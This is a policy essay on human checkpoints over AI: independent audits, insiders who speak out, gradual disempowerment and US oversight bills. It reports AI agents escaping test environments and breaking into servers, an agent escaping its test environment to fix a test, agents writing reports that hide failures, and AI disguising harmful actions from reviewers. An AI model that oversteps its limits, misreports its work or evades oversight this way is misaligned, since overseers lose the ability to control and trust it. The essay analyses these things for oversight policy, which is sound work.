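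An earlier document shows what a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 using one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

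### Who can look on the public's behalf

If the public can't see a decision, it may have to rely on someone who can, such as the outside evaluator METR. METR's *Updates* records three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor each company's internal agents. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence, though METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. A company would be unlikely to publish such criticism of itself.

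METR works on terms that the companies agree to. For its October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, METR relied only on the company's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR saw far more and could disclose that redactions had taken place. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

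Tests of the models themselves are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. They add that most risk management at AI companies remains voluntary.

METR had competence, several weeks and a great deal of information at Anthropic, but it fell short of a meaningful checkpoint because it had no authority to stop anything. Legislators have authority but much less expertise, time and information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Members of Congress could read it in private, which would largely address the worry about helping competitors, provided nobody leaked it.

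Government inspectors have the power that METR lacks. The federal inspectors who examined Medicare refusals could demand insurers' files, choose cases at random, and include patients who had never complained. A year after they published their findings, Medicare tightened its rules on when insurers may refuse care. Their main weakness was delay, since they published in 2022 about decisions from 2019. Such a delay matters more for AI agents whose success rate can double in seven months than for knee operations.

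Private auditing has worked less well where the organisation decides whether it needs an audit. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and an employer can conclude that its recruiters make the decisions themselves. An employer whose recruiters have little real say may therefore avoid the audit that would reveal this.

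Courts can force a company to hand over documents and pay damages, but only if someone sues. Most of Cigna's patients had no reason to suspect a 1.2-second review until journalists described it. Courts are also slow. The denials dated from 2022, and three years later judges were still deciding which legal claims could proceed.

### Employees who speak out

The public learned about PxDx, nH Predict and Lavender largely from people who had worked with them. Insiders have a better record of exposing hidden decisions than auditors do, but they risk losing their jobs and sometimes going to prison.

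On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

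Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident that summer. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

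The two accounts may overlap, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other staff. Outsiders who don't know what the researchers shared can't say whether OpenAI treated them fairly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, and its most lasting effect may be on that work. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, drew on interviews with employees. If staff at any AI company think a frank answer could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, however much access the contract promises.

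The law protects only some disclosures by staff. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. It does not name private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. A clear list of what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect employees and the company's legitimate secrets.

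### Whether scandals bring an audience in the end

An optimist could reply that hidden decisions rarely stay hidden. Newspapers reported on Cigna's batches, and lawsuits and new laws followed. The OpenAI incident that METR investigated is a more striking example. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For two weeks, the company paused a type of training on its latest models intended for release. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

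The attention seems to have changed how OpenAI works. Its count of contributions to safety and alignment research rose by 77 per cent between January and September, which the company attributed partly to the aftermath of the incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules. A scandal can evidently draw public attention to decisions that outsiders had not thought about a few months earlier.

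But scandals often come late. Cigna had used PxDx for about a decade before ProPublica wrote about it. In Britain, faulty accounting software called Horizon made it look as though people who ran local post offices had stolen money, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. *Computer Weekly* reported the problem in 2009, but Parliament didn't quash most of the convictions until 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. Horizon wasn't AI, and its victims knew they had lost their savings, reputations or freedom. Many had been told that nobody else was having trouble with the system. People harmed by a decision they didn't know about would find it even harder to find one another.

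The harm a hidden practice does before it comes to light depends on how many decisions the organisation makes in the meantime. If the practice has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light each year, it will stay hidden for five years on average. At the rate ProPublica reported, Cigna's doctors would sign about nine million denials in that time. An insurer can repay patients afterwards if it can find them. Over the same period, an AI company would have trained several generations of models, each with help from the last, and could not easily undo any mistakes its agents had made.

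Exposure also depends on evidence that an AI system may be able to alter. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safeguards show that this concern is plausible, although OpenAI discovered and disclosed what they had done.

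Other choices would never produce an individual victim for journalists to interview. One is how an AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which affects everyone slightly. METR had planned to check that division at Anthropic, but according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

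## What human checkpoints can do for control of advanced AI

Legislators could in principle also require a human checkpoint for hidden technical decisions, such as a change to the code that trains an AI model. The reviewer would increasingly be checking work by a system that knows more than they do, and might soon catch very few mistakes, but a checkpoint can have other uses besides catching mistakes.

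### Four contributions

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and a human controller must approve each major switching operation. The controller might notice an order that would black out a city. Employing controllers on every shift makes automation less profitable, so other grid operators may be slower to adopt it. The controllers also stay familiar with the grid and could run it by hand if necessary. A regulator can also halt the system by telling the controllers to withhold approval.

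| Contribution | What the human needs | Once the AI knows far more than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a harmful act | Enough knowledge and time to recognise it | Weakens most, except where the harm is obvious or an independent instrument can detect it |
| Slowing the spread of delegation | No special knowledge, as long as the review costs time or money | Still works, but organisations have more to gain by removing the checkpoint |
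| Keeping human skill and institutions alive | Regular practice at doing the work without AI | Still possible, but the practice looks more and more wasteful |
| Preserving a legal point at which to stop | Authority to refuse, and a way to manage without the system | Lasts longest, if the AI obeys and people can still do the work |

A person who signs everything contributes almost nothing to the first three. The legal stopping point can remain even after years of careless signing, because the person can still refuse to sign the next decision. But a right to stop is of little use to an organisation that can't manage without the AI.

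Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day, and an official working without AI can decide 20. The agency would need 500 officials to replace the AI. If it has kept only 25 to sign the AI's decisions, they could decide 500 claims a day without it, and the backlog would grow by 9,500 a day. A minister could order the agency to stop using the AI but would face intense pressure to reverse the order within days. If officials instead routinely decided a tenth of all claims without AI, the agency would keep 50 people practised at deciding claims, enough to handle the most urgent tenth in an emergency.

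### Losing influence without a revolt

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that is slower than the AI takeover in many accounts of AI risk and doesn't require any AI to rebel. The paper starts from the reasons large institutions serve people. One is that people control them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions have always needed people to function. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff. A ruler who treats people badly enough loses the work that keeps the state running.

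If AI does that work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer have this reason to look after people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses little when its citizens go on strike. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. Companies that employ hardly anyone can lobby for looser rules, and media written largely by AI can make further delegation seem sensible. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent. It might even end in extinction, because people need land, energy and food that more competitive users would want. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and don't think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough.

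*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests how this might happen inside a government. Public outrage draws politicians' attention to a few issues, which makes human deliberation look inefficient. Officials therefore delegate more to AI, lose practice, and eventually can't challenge its decisions. People keep their votes and formal authority, so the government becomes something like a nominal checkpoint.

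The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether people can still regain their influence. By that test, a human checkpoint that changes few decisions can be valuable if it preserves a way for people to take decisions back from AI.

### Whether public demand would interrupt the process

Public demand for human decision-makers could give institutions a new reason to need people. Even if an AI did all of a ministry's work, the ministry would still need humans for the public to accept its rulings. Kulveit and colleagues list possible remedies that include requirements for human oversight of critical decisions and cultural norms that favour human agency.

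Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are implausible because they treat the public as passive. These scenarios include many feedbacks that make the problem worse and hardly any that would slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. According to the psychological theory of *reactance*, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before that AI exists.

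This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody objects, but it is a reason to expect conflict rather than human control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a government may come out stronger after suppressing a revolt. People who depend on AI for their income or grow attached to AI companions might also campaign against restrictions.

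Public demand for human decision-makers also gives people less leverage than their labour did. When thousands of officials strike, their office closes, but a ministry that needs only a signature can find somebody else to sign. The public would have to reject decisions that a human signed without really making, and people outside an organisation can rarely tell which those are. Demand could also weaken without anyone intending it if AI produces most of what people read and watch, since that partly shapes what they want.

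Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. His main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, is that some people will still own the companies and run the governments if developers achieve *alignment*, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Those people could tax AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

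If that is right, it matters which humans a checkpoint leaves in charge. A rule that the head of an AI company must approve every major decision would keep a human in control but would not help anyone else. Spreading approval among many independent officials would help more, because a leader who needs thousands of people to carry out an order has to worry that some will refuse.

An office can also keep its formal power for centuries after losing its real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. The monarchy is a poor precedent for losing power unnoticed, however. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II lost the throne in 1688.

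Davidson also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If an AI were both wiser and reliably aligned, refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake. A checkpoint would then make decisions worse, much as the reviewer in the error calculation made a very accurate machine worse. This argument is convincing if people have strong evidence that the AI is aligned. Without that evidence, a checkpoint is a form of insurance, and its drawbacks have to be weighed against the chance that the AI is less wise or less aligned than it seems.

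Since the process would be gradual, Davidson thinks people could deal with problems as they appeared, with help from better AI. But governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is especially risky if, as in the "failure by success" sequence, people notice the loss of human expertise only after the experts have gone.

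### Systems that advise and systems that act

A lasting demand for human decision-makers could change which AI systems developers build. If a court or hospital must have a person decide, it gains little from a system that can act by itself. It has more reason to pay for one that gives accurate advice, along with the evidence for it and an estimate of its uncertainty.

Some researchers think that such systems would also be safer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task, rather than a single mind pursuing goals. For example, one service could propose designs for a power station, another could look for faults, and a third could explain the trade-offs, while people chose what to build. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats intelligence as a resource that people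 can direct through structured workflows, without autonomous agents with their own agendas.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a related design called *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The developers would train the system to understand the world rather than to pursue goals or please its users. It could advise scientists. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

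The threshold for blocking would have to be very low. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If every action were just below the limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 per cent a day. Most actions would be far safer, but the guardrail would need to estimate the chances of extremely rare events accurately.

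People have long disputed whether advisory systems could survive competition. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* traces the dispute to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a group of AI safety researchers for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to be a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a member of the group, replied that a safe tool would be hard to build and that it was not obvious that developers would choose to build one.

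Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case against tools, on both economic and technical grounds. A tool has to wait for someone to read its advice and carry it out, so a trading firm that relied on one would lose to a firm whose software placed its own orders. An agent can also learn better, because it can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and which calculations deserve more effort. So even a company that wanted only good advice would be tempted to build an agent to provide it.

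Later critics replied that tools and agents might specialise instead. Early chatbots gained nearly all their ability from learning to predict text, and developers then turned this predictor into an assistant with a little extra training. On this view, the powerful part was the predictor, which was a tool. The reply is weaker now, because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

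Developers have also chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they build them because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Many Claude Code users turned off its approval requests, which is further evidence for Gwern's economic argument.

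But Gwern's argument assumes that customers are allowed to choose the agent. A law that reserved a decision for humans would remove much of an agent's advantage in that market, and advisory products could then do well. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler's work leaves largely unexplored when people would still want agents. Public demand for human decision-makers suggests a partial answer. People would be least willing to let agents decide matters such as prison sentences, and most willing to use them for their own errands and for work that strangers never see.

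A human-in-the-loop mandate also affects only who takes the final step, not how the developer trained the system. A company could take a powerful agent, remove its ability to act, and sell it as an adviser. If the agent had picked up its own aims during training, it could still pursue them through its advice. Drexler and Bengio want systems without such aims. That would require rules or incentives for training, and people who ask for a human judge or doctor are not demanding those.

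### When an AI shapes its reviewer's beliefs

The people who oversee a capable AI depend on it for much of what they know about its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes describe reasoning that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. Experienced programmers often assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is correct. These mistakes can happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

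*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for *situational disempowerment*, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. Even at that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of such cases daily. Users also tended to rate these conversations favourably, so their ratings would not reveal the problem.

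Sharma and colleagues do not count deference alone as disempowerment. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis because it is usually right may be using it sensibly. But a reviewer may be unable to tell sensible deference from being misled by the AI, since both feel like agreeing with good advice.

Human review might work less well against an AI that deliberately misled its reviewers. The earlier calculation of errors after review used a single catch rate for all of a machine's mistakes, but an AI that could predict what its reviewer would notice could make harmful actions look harmless. The reviewer might still catch half of its honest mistakes but almost none of its deliberate ones. Planting known errors in the cases under review would not reveal this difference unless the planted errors were as well disguised as the AI's.

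Reviewers need a source of information that the AI can't alter. A grid controller could read voltages from separate meters, and an engineer could examine the original logs instead of the agent's summary. A second AI from another developer could look for faults, though two systems with similar training may miss the same ones. Limiting an AI to giving advice does not solve the problem, because an AI whose advice people always follow has as much influence as one that can act.

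### The hardest decisions to make people care about

People mostly ask for a human in visible decisions about fairness, and rarely in technical ones, such as whether an AI agent may edit the software that monitors it. These decisions also require different skills, so someone who listens carefully to a benefit claimant may be unable to spot a sabotaged safety test.

Yet these technical decisions can take the least work to review properly. Suppose an AI company makes 20 major decisions a year about starting large training runs or giving its agents new powers. If ten experts spent a week on each, the reviews would take 200 weeks of work a year, or about four full-time jobs. The company that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs 125 reviewers to spend six minutes on each. Public demand is therefore strongest for decisions that take many people to review carefully, even though those reviews add little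 to control of AI. It is weakest for these technical decisions, where a few experts could add much more.

Even a country that reviewed those decisions carefully could fall behind rivals that didn't. How far behind depends on whether the reviews delay it once or continually. Suppose two countries' AI industries both double in size each year. If one pauses for a month to make its systems safer and then continues at full speed, it stays about 6 per cent smaller than its rival. If permanent checkpoints slow its growth by a tenth instead, it will be half its rival's size after ten years and a quarter after twenty. A few slow reviews of major decisions are closer to the single pause, while requiring approval for every action is closer to the permanent slowdown.

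Rivals may have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Jedlička points out that the EU, China and the United States have very different institutions, and expects AI to spread through them at different speeds. The Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and presumably would not want to lose that control to AI. Its checkpoints would protect the party's control rather than citizens' influence, but they might still slow delegation. Davidson adds that only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. They would still have to agree on what each would give up, and no division is obviously fair.

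### What a weak checkpoint can still buy

Even poor reviewers can expose an AI that needs approval for several harmful actions, which makes a long campaign of sabotage riskier for the AI. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a plainly dangerous command. If an AI needed ten such commands approved, and ten reviewers who were no better each judged one independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 77 per cent. A single refusal could lead the company to investigate. This safeguard fails if one action is enough to cause disaster, or if the AI finds a disguise that fools every reviewer.

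A human checkpoint also provides a witness to the process. Insiders were able to describe Cigna's denials and Israel's target lists because humans had taken part in them. A person who has to sign off on a decision can also refuse, resign, or testify in court. They don't need to understand the AI better than it understands itself, but they do need to know what they are signing and have some protection if they speak out.

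When a person signs off on a decision, courts and legislators have someone to hold responsible. This can improve decisions if that person, or the executive who set their targets, had the power to act differently. Otherwise it only creates another moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for something they couldn't control.

A delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. If checkpoints delayed full automation of a ministry by two years, the government could use the time to test the systems, train staff to work without them and write rules for turning them off. Or it could gradually dismiss the staff while citing officials' signatures as proof that humans were still in charge. The ministry would then still be fully automated, only two years later, and fewer people would be able to reverse it.

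## Whether AI safety advocates should campaign for human-in-the-loop mandates

Groups that campaign to reduce the risks of advanced AI have much less money than the companies they want to regulate, and they have limited time with legislators. They could use both to demand laws that require a human to make important decisions. Most people say they want such laws, and unions have shown how to pass them. Or the groups could leave those laws to the unions and concentrate on the companies that build the most capable models.

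### What safety groups and unions have asked for

Safety groups have so far mostly focused on AI companies. In September, twenty organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for a federal AI law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models with or without the companies' consent, and states to keep the power to pass further rules. They did not ask Congress to reserve any decision for a human.

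Unions ask more directly for human decision-makers. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 US unions, wants human oversight of employment decisions, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters were backing a Massachusetts bill similar to their California bills. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who wanted politicians to ensure that "the human being is in charge of society".

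The two movements have already worked together. In spring 2026, ARI, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute joined the AFL-CIO and several large unions in a letter to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories asked for a federal law that protected workers' rights and livelihoods and let states go further. They did not ask for a human in the loop, even with so many unions involved. They gave no reason for leaving it out, and may have wanted a short list that everyone could sign.

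### Popularity, allies and time

A campaign for human-in-the-loop mandates would start with broad public goodwill. The Guardian (2026) reported an AFL-CIO poll in which 95 per cent of US workers wanted such requirements for AI decisions. But the AFL-CIO campaigns for these rules, and few people reject a safeguard when its drawbacks aren't mentioned, so the poll is weak evidence of how hard voters would fight for a mandate.

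A survey experiment suggests that advocates may not need mandates to win public support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between paired hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. Putting governments rather than companies in charge had about a quarter of that effect. These preferences did not differ between respondents on the political left and right.

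In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people preferred governments to companies as the authority over AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two in the workplace, where unions have pushed hardest for mandates. The study didn't ask about human decision-makers, so it can't show whether a mandate would be more popular than an alternative such as a safety test. It does show that advocates can appeal directly to the public's concern for safety.

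Unions would also bring members, lobbyists and experience, but they sometimes want the same policy as safety groups for a different reason. Wilkins's *Injury to One* describes how union leaders joined Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 in calling for a pause on AI development until workers had adequate safety nets. If Congress created generous benefits for workers who lost their jobs to AI, or passed the 32-hour working week that the car workers' union wants, unions would have much less reason to support a pause, but the risk of losing control of AI would be unchanged. Allies can help pass a bill without sharing the same motives, but safety groups should expect to lose some allies whose demands have been met.

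Mandates might also help indirectly, by getting legislators used to the idea that the law can forbid delegating decisions to AI. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys US bills of this kind and finds them spreading through healthcare, education, criminal justice and other fields. Texas has prohibited using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, such as deciding whom to discharge. Legislators who have voted for such laws may more readily accept that certain decisions at an AI company also need a person. But they may also feel that they have already done enough about AI.

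The argument that mandates delay more capable AI is weaker. Requirements for hiring or hospital software slow the use of AI there, but they affect the development of new models mainly by reducing AI companies' revenue. Suppose mandates cover uses that bring in a tenth of a company's revenue, and reduce sales for those uses by a fifth. The company loses 2 per cent of its revenue, which it makes up in about eleven days if its revenue is doubling every year. Workplace mandates would therefore hardly delay more capable models, but they could still give employees and government departments years to adapt, which is a good reason for unions to want them.

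### What a campaign could get wrong

A weak mandate can be worse than none. Khan describes bills that would let a business avoid disclosing its use of AI if a human did any review of the document, such as one about a patient's care. Patients would then know less than if no human had reviewed the document. Khan also cites critics who have called the human in the loop "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction".

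Advocates can reply that they would campaign only for strong mandates, but they don't control what legislators finally pass. California's SB 947 lost its requirement for an independent investigation on the way to the governor. Let *S* be the good that a strong mandate would do, *W* the harm that a weak one would do by making people feel safe, and *q* the chance that a mandate, if one passes, is strong. The campaign does more good than harm only if:

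q > W / (S + W)

If a weak mandate does a quarter as much harm as a strong one does good, *q*, the chance that the resulting mandate is strong, has to be above 20 per cent for a campaign to be worthwhile on average, and above 50 per cent if the harm and the good are equal. Safety groups could improve their odds of getting a strong mandate by deciding in advance which provisions they won't give up, and by publicly opposing the bill if legislators remove them. Unions would find it harder to oppose a weakened bill, because even a weak mandate may save their members' jobs.

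Mandates can also shift blame to badly paid reviewers, but legislators have begun to look for remedies. AB 2575, a Californian proposal, would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Khan reports that an earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Such provisions would make it safer for workers to disagree with the AI. But a law that protects nurses from liability must leave the hospital or the developer liable, or an injured patient may have nobody to sue.

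Where a machine is safer than a person, a mandate can lead to more deaths. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that the self-driving truck industry argues its vehicles will prevent deaths, while critics call them dangerous. Suppose ordinary trucks kill 100 people a year in one state and driverless trucks would kill 50. A law that required an operator in every cab would still let the software drive, but it would remove most of the saving in wages, so haulage companies might keep their ordinary trucks. About 50 more people would then die each year than if the companies had switched. Advocates can avoid this by supporting mandates only where there is no good evidence that the machine is safer, or where a single mistake could be irreversible, and by insisting on a date for reviewing the evidence.

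Safety groups that defended requiring a human operator in trucks after such evidence appeared would also damage their own credibility. Opponents could answer their other warnings with the R Street Institute's charge against the Teamsters, that safety arguments are a cover for protecting jobs. Losing credibility would make it harder to pass a federal law, which will probably need votes from both parties.

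The main drawback of campaigning for these mandates is probably the time it would take from other work. A senator's adviser who has an hour for AI safety can hear about dismissals or about the training of new models, but not much about both. Unions will campaign for workplace mandates whether or not safety groups help, so safety groups would add little. They can add much more where no union has many members, as is the case for most decisions AI companies make about their own models. Safety groups could reasonably endorse workplace bills that give reviewers real authority, while focusing most of their effort on AI developers.

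### Checkpoints for the companies that build AI

Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would put checkpoints on developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. None has become law.

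The FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which had a Republican sponsor and would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. Her version contains no binding federal safety standards, and the original sponsor has not formally joined it.

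Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan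 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The bills differ much as a human in the loop differs from a human on the loop. Under MONITOR, a model can't go ahead until the regulator agrees. Under SAFE, a model that meets the standards could apparently go ahead unless the Secretary objected, so an overworked department might let a dangerous model through by failing to object.

The table compares these approaches with an ordinary human-in-the-loop mandate.

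| Policy | What it would stop | How it could become hollow | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop mandate | Decisions that take effect without a person's approval | Reviewers approve too fast or know too little | Labour departments and other regulators |
| Liability (SAFE) | Risks that cost a company more than it gains from them | The company disputes the cause or can't pay | Injured parties, through the courts |
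| Outside audits (FRONTIER, MONITOR) | False safety claims, if the auditors find them | The company picks a friendly auditor or keeps poor records | Auditors, who report to the regulator |
| Licensing (MONITOR) | The release of any advanced model without permission | The regulator sets easy conditions, or the company uses the model only internally | The regulator |
| State testing before release, with power to block (SAFE) | The release of models that the government judges too dangerous | Congress sets a very high bar for blocking, or hires too few evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |

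Liability doesn't depend on inspectors, but it can't make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. So the company has at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful, and even less if victims can't prove what caused the harm.

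Audits can reveal problems before anyone is harmed if auditors can see what happened. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent checks and records that companies make as events happen. Without such records, an auditor who arrives months later may have only the company's account of why it went ahead. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so safety groups may soon need to argue more about the quality of audits than about whether they happen.

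Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A model that left its developer's staff less and less able to check its work might never meet that test, because no particular disaster would be imminent. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

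A narrow test protects companies from arbitrary bans, and a government with broad power to block models could use it against firms it disliked. But a regulator that has to prove imminent danger will usually act late.

Two further proposals would preserve the ability to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

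That provision is a human-in-the-loop mandate, and it applies to the hidden technical decisions for which the public rarely demands one. Safety groups therefore don't have to choose between mandates and rules for developers. But "meaningful human oversight", like similar phrases, could require little in practice, depending on what CAISI specifies. Most of the draft's measures would also start only 18 months after the president signs it, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

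### A strong mandate for training runs

CAISI or Congress could make such a mandate much harder to evade by specifying which decisions need review and the minimum time for each review, requiring test cases and the publication of override rates, protecting reviewers who refuse, and setting a date to reassess the mandate. These rules could apply, for example, to an AI company's decision to start a large training run.

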